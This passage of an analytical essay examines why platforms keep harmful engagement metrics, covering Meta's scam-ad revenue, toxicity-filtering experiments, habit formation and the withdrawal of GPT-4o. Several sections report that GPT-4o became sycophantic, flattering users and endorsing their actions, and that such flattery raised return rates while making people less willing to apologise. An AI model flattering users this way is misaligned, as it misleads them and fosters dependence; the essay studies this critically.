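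Because the four quantities multiply, a 5 per cent fall in time per user cuts revenue by 5 per cent if the others stay the same. Profit falls by a larger percentage. Suppose revenue is 100 and the company has fixed costs of 60, such as salaries and data centres, which it pays however much people use the site, so its profit is 40. If time per user falls by 5 per cent, revenue falls to 95 and profit to 35, a drop in profit of 12.5 per cent.

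The company could try to make up the loss by showing about 5.3 per cent more adverts per hour, which users might hardly notice. In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, 1,810 American Facebook users installed a browser extension that could hide adverts. Hiding 82 per cent of them increased the time people spent on Facebook by only 6 per cent. This suggests that adding a few adverts would probably reduce use very little, although the experiment didn't test that. Selling more adverts may also lower their price. But a finance director could reply that if extra adverts are profitable, the company should show them anyway and keep the 5 per cent of time as well.

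### How a past gain becomes an obligation

Inside a company, a gain becomes part of next year's target. Outside it, investors and suppliers also come to rely on the gain.

Suppose investors value the company in the example above at 25 times its yearly profit. It is worth 1,000 when profit is 40 and 875 when profit is 35. If investors also take the fall in profit as a sign that growth is over, and will now pay only 20 times profit, the company is worth 700. A 5 per cent fall in time spent has then reduced the value of shareholders' investment by 30 per cent. The company loses the revenue year after year, but the share price falls at once because investors price in the future losses. This turns a lasting loss of income into a reversal cost, and executives who own shares bear part of it.

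Spending commitments make profit more sensitive to a fall in revenue. If the company has signed contracts to spend another 10 on data centres, its fixed costs are 70, and the same fall in time spent cuts profit from 30 to 25, or by 16.7 per cent. The company might have been able to give up that revenue before it signed the contracts.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta planned capital expenditure of up to $72 billion that year as it competed in AI, and that Zuckerberg had assured investors that the advertising business could pay for it. The article, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, also described internal documents about income from adverts that broke Meta's rules. According to one, from 2025, Meta was concerned that cutting this income abruptly could affect its business projections. So at least some people at Meta treated income that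 the company knew it shouldn't have as part of a forecast it had to meet.

### What it costs to hide toxic posts

To find out how much revenue a platform would lose by removing harmful content, researchers can hide that content from some users and watch what they do. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) did this without the platforms' help in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter adverts, and had them install an extension in their desktop browsers. For two weeks the extension only recorded their activity. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of them, chosen at random. A classifier estimated what share of people would call each text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave the discussion. The extension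 hid a text if that share was above 30 per cent.

The extension hid about 7 per cent of the content the platforms served to these users. Their time on Facebook fell by 9.2 per cent and on YouTube by 6.8 per cent. Time on Twitter did not change significantly, but people opened the site less often. The number of adverts fell by 27 per cent on Facebook and 6 per cent on Twitter. The extension hid very few adverts, and the researchers counted those as seen, so the fall came from people using the sites less.

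The number of adverts shown on Facebook fell three times as much as the time people spent there, because Facebook places adverts between posts and people went through 23 per cent fewer posts and comments. The number of adverts per hour therefore depends on how fast people scroll, so a company that looked only at time spent would underestimate its loss.

Using typical advertising prices, the researchers put the lost revenue at about $440 over the six weeks. The experiment was small, though, and Facebook has about 3 billion users. The price of each advert would have to rise by 37 per cent to make up for showing 27 per cent fewer. Advertisers might pay more to appear on a more civil site, but the researchers doubt they would pay much more. Many advertisers voiced concern about Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and its advert prices fell in 2023, but by 2024 those prices were higher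 than before he took over.

The people whose feeds were filtered also spent 22 per cent more time on 38 related websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that filters its feeds when its competitors don't may therefore lose some of its users' time to them. If a regulator required every platform to filter, each would probably lose less.

These figures may overstate what a platform would lose. The extension hid posts without replacing them, whereas Facebook could show other posts chosen for that user. The participants were also heavy desktop users, who may not be typical. When toxic posts were hidden, people's own posts became less toxic, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter. If this happened across a whole platform, conversations might improve enough to attract people who now avoid them, an effect that an experiment on a few hundred scattered users can't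 measure.

It is also unclear whether the filtering was good for users. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments, yet there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again. This suggests that people can be drawn to content they would rather avoid. But *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment with 664 people, found that symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse when toxic content was filtered for six weeks. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect. The researchers think people became lonelier because they no longer saw what those around them were arguing about.

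Toxic posts can still harm the people they attack, and the researchers cite evidence linking online hate speech to violence. But a platform that keeps these posts isn't necessarily exploiting its readers, so the experiment is better evidence about the cost of removing them than about the benefits.

### Meta's income from scam adverts

Adverts for fraud are much more clearly harmful. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10.1 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, according to documents that Reuters obtained. Its income from the most clearly suspicious scam adverts was about $7 billion a year, according to another document. Meta banned advertisers only if its systems put the probability of fraud at 95 per cent or more. It charged other likely fraudsters more for their adverts, a policy it called "penalty bids".

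According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. This limit included revenue lost when the team blocked legitimate adverts by mistake. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. In 2020, Anna Stepanov's team at Facebook had faced a similar limit on a metric instead of revenue, and couldn't launch a fix that materially lowered "meaningful social interactions". Once a team has reached a revenue limit, it can't take further action that would reduce revenue, even with better evidence of fraud.

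Meta also compared this income with the fines it expected, which were up to $1 billion. A document from November 2024 said that scam adverts with a higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and denied that Meta's policy was to act only if forced. He also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. Stone may be right about the estimate, but his account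 of the limit is hard to reconcile with the manager's remark about guardrails. The documents do support him in one respect, since they show that Meta planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025 and 5.8 per cent in 2027, though at a pace that protected its income.

Ending these adverts would also cost Meta much less than $16 billion, even if the estimate were accurate. Meta sells adverts by auction, so when it bans a fraudster, the space goes to the next bidder. If the fraudster would have paid $10 and a legitimate business pays $9, Meta loses $1. Stone said that in tests of the penalty bids, reports of scams fell and advertising revenue fell only slightly.

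Meta's experience in China shows that it could reduce banned advertising quickly. Chinese companies spent over $18 billion in 2024 on Meta adverts aimed at people abroad, and Meta calculated that 19 per cent of this income came from scams and other banned content. A special team reduced the share to 9 per cent in the second half of that year. Then, according to a document that mentions "follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to 16 per cent. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. But in May 2025, when an employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies behind many of the banned adverts, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high".

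Meta therefore knew how to halve the problem within six months. This fits the view that revenue was the obstacle, but it also shows how much depended on what managers decided.

### Short-run losses and long-run gains

Critics of the revenue explanation argue that the conflict is between short-term and long-term income. A service that annoys or cheats people may earn more this quarter, but eventually they leave or stop trusting it, and advertisers leave too. On this view, a company that looked far enough ahead would remove the harm out of self-interest, and harmful metrics persist because most tests are too short to show the later loss.

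Google found support for this in its search adverts. An A/B test may show that extra adverts bring extra clicks, but people who keep seeing poor adverts gradually learn to ignore all of them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this "ads blindness". The opposite, "sightedness", is when good adverts make people more willing to click. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that both depend on the quality of the adverts people have already seen or clicked, including the pages they lead to. Google's team built a model that predicts a change's long-term effect from early measurements. Google used the findings to halve the number of adverts on its mobile search pages and to give quality more weight in its auctions.

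Halving the number of adverts need not reduce total clicks, because the worst adverts attract few. Suppose four adverts receive 4, 3, 0.6 and 0.4 clicks per hundred searches, 8 in total. Removing the last two leaves 7. If people then trust the remaining adverts more and click on them 14 per cent more often, the total returns to about 8. Hohnhold and O'Brien conclude that websites in general could show fewer adverts with a neutral or even positive long-term effect on their business.

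*Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes a similar test in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications. Their use of Facebook fell at first, but the analysts suspected that happier users would eventually come back more, so they kept the experiment running for a year. Use slowly recovered, and by the end this group was using Facebook more than people who received the usual number of notifications. Facebook would have rejected the change after an ordinary test lasting a few weeks.

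Some improvements don't reduce engagement even in the short term. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram used to choose notifications by how likely people were to click on them, which favoured people who would have opened the app anyway. When Instagram instead estimated how much difference each notification would make, it sent substantially fewer and saw no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later change that made notifications less repetitive, which again reduced their number while raising the share that people clicked. Both are Meta's own accounts of successful projects, and companies probably publish less about their failures.

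Taking a long-term view doesn't always benefit users, though. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, describes a nine-year experiment in which a group of Facebook users saw no adverts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite one of its estimates, which implies that showing 10 per cent fewer adverts would increase time on Facebook by a little under 1 per cent. Even over nine years, adverts drove few people away, so Facebook has little commercial reason to show fewer. The quality of adverts may matter more than their number. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues replaced people's targeted adverts with ones meant for other users, time on Facebook eventually fell by 13 per cent, which fits Google's finding that people respond to the quality of what they have seen.

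A company's self-interest can therefore lead it to correct a harm that eventually reduces use or clicks. It helps much less when the harm falls on outsiders or on users who stay. Someone who loses their savings to a fraud may keep using Facebook because their family is there, and the fraudster keeps buying adverts.

Even a profitable correction may look too expensive. Suppose that removing a harmful feature costs 5 in the first year and brings in an extra 2 each year after that. The company breaks even only after three and a half years. A manager with an annual target will miss it, and may change jobs before the gain arrives. The manager also can't be sure there will be a gain until somebody has run a test at a loss for long enough to find out. The long-run objection therefore changes the explanation but doesn't refute it. Some harmful metrics may persist because companies depend too much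 on short-term revenue.

### Whether retention is a better goal

If short horizons are the problem, a company could optimise for retention, meaning whether people still return weeks or months later. Retention can reflect harms that clicks don't, since people who regret using a service may stop.

But it is hard to optimise directly. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain why this is so at Pinterest, where people find and save images. Data on who returns is sparse and arrives late, and nobody can say which of many recommendations brought a person back. They therefore looked for behaviour within a single visit that predicts later use. They took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and tried to predict who would be active on at least three days in each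 of the next two. About 4 per cent were. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, their model correctly identified the regular user 65 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Saving images and exploring related ones in depth were good signs. Skimming many subjects was a bad sign after the team adjusted for how much each person had seen, though it had looked like a good one before. Pinterest now rewards recommendations that lead to deeper exploration and penalises images that people open and quickly abandon. In A/B tests, both engagement and retention improved.

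This is more discriminating than counting clicks, but it still partly rewards time spent. Wang and colleagues also found that people who stayed more than five minutes typically came back about 2.2 hours sooner than those who stayed less. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and keen users may both stay longer and return sooner. Still, they cite it to support rewarding behaviour that leads to longer visits. A company can set out to optimise for the long term and end up rewarding longer sessions, because it can measure those today.

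Retention is itself a proxy metric. It is probably closer to users' interests than clicks are, especially when users can easily leave, but people also return to services out of habit or because their friends are there. Facebook's notification test shows why it matters which measure a company uses to make the final decision. The company could celebrate the result because use ended up higher. If people had been happier but had used Facebook slightly less, managers who cared about use would have had a reason to restore the notifications.

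### Subscriptions and advertising

A subscription company has no direct reason to lengthen a visit, because an extra hour of use earns it no extra fee. The extra hour may even cost it money, since a chatbot needs computing power for every answer. But the company has a strong reason to do whatever stops people from cancelling, because its revenue depends on how long they keep paying. If a service charges $20 a month and 5 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $400. If the company reduces cancellations to 4 per cent, the average rises to 25 months and $500.

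In practice this can mean optimising engagement after all. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimate that Netflix would lose 12 per cent of its viewing if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone instead of personalising. Most of the researchers worked at Netflix. They treat the amount and variety of viewing as a strong proxy for the value of recommendations to the company, because both correlate with satisfaction and retention, but they decline to make precise claims about the value to users. Netflix still has a reason to want people to watch more, though it is less direct than Facebook's.

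Subscriptions also exclude people. In their study of Facebook, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used their experimental results to simulate a version that charged users and showed no adverts. It made no more profit than the version with adverts, and users as a whole were worse off, because people are much more sensitive to being charged than to seeing adverts. When users in the simulation could choose between the two versions, about 17 per cent paid. The simulations assume that the quality of the content stays the same, so they leave out the main argument for subscriptions, which is that a company with no adverts to sell would have less reason to promote divisive or compulsive content.

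OpenAI makes a version of that argument for ChatGPT. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It tells users, "Our goals are aligned with yours," reasoning that people who find ChatGPT useful will want to subscribe for the long term. It also says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness.

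These two claims are compatible if people return only because ChatGPT helps them. But the flattering update of April 2025 had also made people more likely to return, and two months after the statement, OpenAI's Code Orange memo set a target for daily users. The argument is also weaker for people who don't pay. If a service shows them adverts, its income depends on how much they use it, because more conversations give it more places to put adverts.

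A subscription also does not guarantee that a company profits only from what is good for its customers. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers in August 2025.

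## The view that users have adapted to the harmful version

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after subscribers protested at losing it. Their protest suggests that harmful metrics may also persist because users adapt. After months with a product tuned to keep them returning, people may come to want that version and object when the company takes it away. Experiments show fairly clearly that past use raises the desire for more. It is less clear how much this deters companies from changing the product.

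### Habit and temptation

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, treat addiction as a combination of habit formation and imperfect self-control. Their model divides time into three-week periods and gives each person a stock of past use, *s*, which changes from one period to the next:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is the person's use in period *t*, in minutes a day, and ρ is the share of the old stock and the latest use that survives into the next period. If ρ were zero, the past would have no effect. In the simplest version of the model, present use then depends on the stock:

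xₜ = b + λsₜ

The term λ measures how strongly the stock raises present use, and *b* is how much the person would use the product without any habit, including use due to temptation. People planning ahead judge an hour on their phone at its real value to them, but when the time comes, they act as if it were worth more (about $1 more, on the researchers' main estimate). They therefore use the phone more than they would have chosen in advance.

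Allcott and colleagues estimate ρ at 0.299 and λ at 1.15. Suppose that a video app introduces autoplay, which directly adds 20 minutes a day (an invented figure), and removes it a few years later. In the first three weeks, people watch 20 minutes a day more. This leaves a stock of 0.299 × 20 = 6.0, which adds 1.15 × 6.0 = 6.9 minutes in the next three weeks, and so on:

| Three-week period | Extra stock | Extra use (minutes a day) |
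|---|---|---|
| 1st with autoplay | 0 | 20.0 |
| 2nd with autoplay | 6.0 | 26.9 |
| 3rd with autoplay | 9.8 | 31.3 |
| Long run with autoplay | 16.7 | 39.3 |
| 1st after removal | 16.7 | 19.3 |
| 2nd after removal | 10.8 | 12.4 |
| 3rd after removal | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| 4th after removal | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Autoplay eventually adds about 39 minutes of use a day, nearly twice its direct effect of 20 minutes. When the app removes autoplay, the direct effect disappears at once, but people still watch 19 minutes a day more than if autoplay had never existed. A harm can therefore continue after its cause is removed, and someone who sleeps less because of the app may still be sleeping less a month later.

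It is harder to explain with this model why a company can't stop. Habit formation doubles the company's eventual loss from removing autoplay, but it spreads that loss over months, and use falls only to its old level. So habit raises the revenue at stake without making autoplay any harder to remove.

### An experiment with payments and limits

Allcott and colleagues estimated the model from an experiment in the spring and summer of 2020. They recruited American adults through adverts on Facebook and Instagram and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. At the start, the 1,933 people in the analysis spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the apps the researchers had picked as especially tempting: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

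The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use of these apps over three weeks, up to $150. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent, compared with people who got no offer. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, as one would expect with habit formation. A weaker craving could explain this, but Allcott and colleagues mention that people may also have let online friendships lapse, or forgotten things they had learned about using the apps.

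Separately, the researchers gave 60 per cent of participants, also chosen at random, a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but the tool reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. In the last three weeks, 78 per cent still had limits tight enough to restrict their use. On average they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have little reason to do. They spent about half of the time they saved on other apps on the phone.

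To estimate how much use comes from poor self-control, the researchers assumed that the limits removed all temptation. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day. Habit formation roughly doubles any lasting change, as in the autoplay example, so ending temptation for good would eventually cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of the original 153.

Only about half of those 48 minutes is an observed reduction. The model also predicts that the limits' effect would grow as people's habits wore off, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. However, most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a figure higher than 31 per cent. The participants were not representative of Americans, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic. *Digital addiction*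 (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary for the Brookings Institution, adds that feeds of short videos have grown enormously since then and may be among the most engaging features of social media.

Individuals also vary widely around the average. In the 2020 survey, 42 per cent of participants said they used their phones the right amount. But for 13 per cent, the model's estimate of use due to poor self-control is more than 100 minutes a day. At 100 minutes each, this group would account for 13 of the average 48 minutes, or more than a quarter. A good part of a company's gain in engagement could therefore come from a fairly small group of people who wish they used the product less.

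People seem to know about their habits without acting on the knowledge. Participants predicted quite accurately how much the payments would reduce their use after the payments ended. The researchers announced the payments three weeks ahead, but people barely cut down in preparation, even though doing so would have made the later reduction easier. Their response was about 12 per cent of what the model predicts for someone who takes full account of the habit. This suggests that warning users that an app is habit-forming would do little, because most of them already know.

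### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

That experiment measured time spent on whole apps, whereas GPT-4o was one version of a product that OpenAI otherwise kept. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Most users lost access to GPT-4o that day, without warning.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately after GPT-5 launched. Some people had lost a way of working built around an older model, and others had lost something more personal. A post with 10,000 upvotes credited GPT-4o with helping its author through anxiety and depression, and praised its "warmth and understanding that felt... human". Three days after the launch, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back, and it did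 so for paying users. He wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies, and that withdrawing the old models so suddenly had been a mistake.

Bringing back GPT-4o was more than a decision to restore a known harm. OpenAI had removed other older models at the same time, and many complaints were about broken routines. But Altman had already said in April that recent updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and its sudden removal would have ended that problem along with everything people liked about the model.

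The restored GPT-4o service also differed slightly from the original. Wu reports that in late September Nick Turley of OpenAI confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Users could still select GPT-4o, but OpenAI had removed it from some of the conversations in which flattery was most dangerous.

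On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas, and preferred the model's style and warmth. By the time of the announcement, newer models let users choose a friendlier tone, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

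Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put OpenAI's figure of 0.1 per cent at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1 per cent of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in 2025, the number would be about 800,000. The percentage is a poor guide to how many people wanted GPT-4o, because free users could not choose it, subscribers had to select it in place of the default, and OpenAI was diverting some conversations away from it. The share of subscribers who chose it would have been more informative.

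Users protested again, sending thousands of messages about GPT-4o during a live podcast with Altman. Some tried to build their own copies using the access OpenAI still offered to software developers. This time OpenAI withdrew the model on schedule. It had given two weeks' notice, and its newer models had adjustable warmth, so the company probably risked less than in August. User attachment had delayed the withdrawal by about six months.

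OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so people who have adapted to one version can influence the next even if they lose the old one. This is harmless if the newer models are only friendlier, but if friendliness also makes them more inclined to agree with users, some of GPT-4o's original fault has survived its retirement. OpenAI's announcement gives no measurements that would show which is the case.

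### What the protesters missed

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Each figure includes the 6 per cent of posts that did both.

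The practical posts fit the adaptation view well. People described learning the model's quirks, working out how to phrase requests and building procedures around its answers. Much of that effort lost its value when GPT-5 arrived, even if GPT-5 was better at the same tasks for a new user.

Lai's percentages describe posts, though, and the posts came from only 381 accounts. People who didn't mind switching to GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Lai also points out that people write on social media for an audience and may exaggerate their grief. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 38 per cent of the English ones and 78 per cent of the Japanese ones. The difference between Lai's 27 per cent and Naito's 38 per cent for English shows how much the estimate depends on which posts a researcher collects and what counts as attachment.

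Naito argues that users' attachment to a model shortens the time in which a company or regulator can change the model's behaviour without serious political or commercial consequences. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma in which late change is difficult because users have become attached. The history of GPT-4o gives the argument some support, although OpenAI was able to bear the consequences in the end.

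Wu's study, published in August 2026, is much larger and covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent its style and the quality of its responses, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent alternative. Some posts gave two reasons. These figures are provisional because an AI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only its sorting of reasons. That check used 200 posts and one human coder.

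Among posts that made a demand, 42 per cent asked OpenAI to restore or keep GPT-4o, while 46 per cent asked it to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. Lai found that posts complaining of a lost choice were more likely to use the language of rights. So part of the anger was about how OpenAI had withdrawn the model. A company can reduce that part by giving notice and keeping both versions available for a time, without keeping the harmful one permanently.

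Many protesters said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by sending identical scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They wrote 14 scenarios, including a recent bereavement and a teenager looking for an AI friend, and ran each one five times per model. An AI judge then scored all 2,100 replies out of 10. Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.115). But recognition of a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while the safety of the advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

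If the newer models are as empathetic as GPT-4o, its users must have missed something else, perhaps its familiar manner or its readiness to agree. Familiarity would count as adaptation. But the test has several weaknesses. Finding no difference doesn't prove there is none, especially when most scores are close to the maximum. The judge was part of the researchers' own scoring platform, and GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the ones most subscribers would have used. The researchers also reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, where, according to Wu, the latest dated version was from November 2024, so they may have tested an older version than the one ChatGPT users missed.

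### A taste for agreement

Adaptation takes time, so a preference that people show in their first conversation with a chatbot probably has another source. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found such a preference for a chatbot that endorsed users' actions. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them a version that endorsed what they had done or one that did not.

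People who talked to the sycophantic version were afterwards about one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. Results were similar for a further 804 people who read a chatbot's reply to an invented dispute.

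Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they would do a week later. But OpenAI's A/B test of its April 2025 update measured actual returns, and people also came back more often to the more flattering version.

These participants had no chance to form a habit with the chatbot in the experiment, although many had presumably used others. So at least some of GPT-4o's appeal was probably there from the start. This makes the harm harder to end than if users had only formed a habit, which would fade once they stopped. A taste for agreement will show up again in the next A/B test, among new users as well as existing ones.

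It is harder to show that regular use turns this taste into dependence. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice styles, and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores.

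But participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, and people who were already becoming lonely may have talked longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show the effect of using one.

Average use stayed at around five minutes a day throughout the four weeks, whereas a growing habit should have increased it. This is weak evidence against habit formation, since many participants were probably just completing the daily task. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the voice that the researchers had designed to be emotionally engaging, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, but they were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users who spent the same amount of time. A feature can evidently raise engagement without deepening dependence, so a company can't tell from a rise in use alone whether it has harmed anyone.

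### Whether users simply want the product

People may keep using these products because they like them. Nobody forces them to come back, and people also form habits that are good for them, such as exercising or practising an instrument. Allcott and colleagues themselves stress that habit formation is not irrational, since it may reflect learning or another investment that pays off later.

Their 2026 summary also includes figures that support this objection. They estimate that overuse caused by poor self-control costs American social media users about $20 billion a year. But studies of individual platforms estimate that each one gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, beyond anything they pay. By these estimates, people would be much worse off without social media, even if they use it too much. The $20 billion leaves out harm to other people and any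 damage that builds up over years, but those would have to be large to reverse the comparison.

The objection relies on revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they do. But people's choices conflict. Someone may open Instagram at midnight and, the next morning, pay for a tool that locks it at eleven. Both are real choices, but an engagement metric counts only the first.

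Researchers can also measure people's stated preferences by asking them what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected for them.

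This finding covers only political tweets, so people may well have been happy with the ranking's other choices. Even so, it shows that a person can want Twitter without wanting what its ranking does to politics, a distinction the objection misses. Such a person's daily visits don't count in favour of the ranking.

Stated preferences do not solve the problem, however. When Milli and colleagues explored ranking by what users said they wanted, they found less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that users already agreed with. Cheng's participants also stated a preference when they rated flattering answers higher. Asking Twitter users what they think exposes a fault in the engagement metric, but asking chatbot users can reward flattery. It might be better to ask people later, for example whether the advice helped them settle the quarrel.

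Deactivation experiments are a cruder test of the objection because they remove the whole product. The 2026 summary describes two. In a 2020 study, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being. In a 2025 study, five additional weeks away from Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations. Both effects are small; even the larger one would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

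The 2020 participants had been spending about an hour a day on Facebook, but were slightly better off without it. If people used Facebook only because it was good for them, the participants should have felt worse. The effects are too small, though, to suggest that most users feel compelled to use something that seriously harms them. People who leave while their friends stay may also miss out, which would reduce the benefit of leaving.

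Deactivation also removes everything people value about a product, whereas reversal would change only how the company ranks posts or trains its chatbot. Someone could be miserable without Facebook and still be better off with a different ranking. The limits in *Digital Addiction* are closer to a reversal, because people kept the apps but limited their use. Most people who had the limit-setting tool chose to keep using it.

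### How quickly habits fade

When the payments in Allcott and colleagues' experiment stopped, about a third of the reduction in use lasted into the next three weeks, and about a fifth into the three weeks after that. Their estimates of ρ and λ imply that a habit shrinks to ρ(1 + λ) = 0.64 of its size every three weeks. It therefore halves in just under five weeks, and about 2 per cent is left after six months.

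The figure for six months is an extrapolation. The researchers calculated ρ and λ from the effects during the payments and in the six weeks afterwards, so the model was bound to match those measurements, and nobody has tested it beyond them. The model also describes average users of social media in 2020. Someone who has spent hours a day confiding in a chatbot may take much longer to adjust, and grief for a lost companion may not fade as the urge to check Instagram does.

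If the estimate is roughly right, habit can make a reversal unpleasant for a few months but can't block it for years. However, the habit starts to fade only when people stop using the harmful version. Between August 2025 and February 2026, it would have almost disappeared in anyone who had moved to a newer model, while subscribers who kept choosing GPT-4o were renewing theirs. Wu found that #keep4o posts peaked around the retirement in February, above the previous August's peak, and then gradually declined. One would expect this decline as people got used to other models, though some may have stopped posting only because they had given up.

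## The view that no user can leave alone

Someone whose habit has faded may still open Instagram every day because their friends make plans there. A few months away doesn't weaken this network effect, since the friends are still on Instagram. If network effects are strong enough, a company can keep optimising a harmful metric without losing the people it harms, because each of them would have to leave without the others.

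### Why nobody moves first

Suppose 11 friends use a social network whose ranking they all dislike. Each gets 1 unit of value from every friend on the same service, or 10 in total. A rival service has a better ranking, worth an extra 4 to each of them, but moving takes effort that costs 2. What each person should do depends on how many of the other ten have already moved:

| Friends who have moved | Value of staying | Value of moving |
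|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 |

If all 11 move, each ends up with 12 instead of 10. But whoever goes first drops from 10 to 2, and has to hope that the rest will follow. Once five have moved, everyone else gains by joining them.

A person who moves bears switching costs, such as learning a new app or losing old photos, whatever anyone else does. Removing these costs would help only a little here, because the first person to move would still fall from 10 to 4. A rule that lets people download their data and take it elsewhere therefore does not solve the problem if their friends stay behind.

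### Early leads and the keyboard dispute

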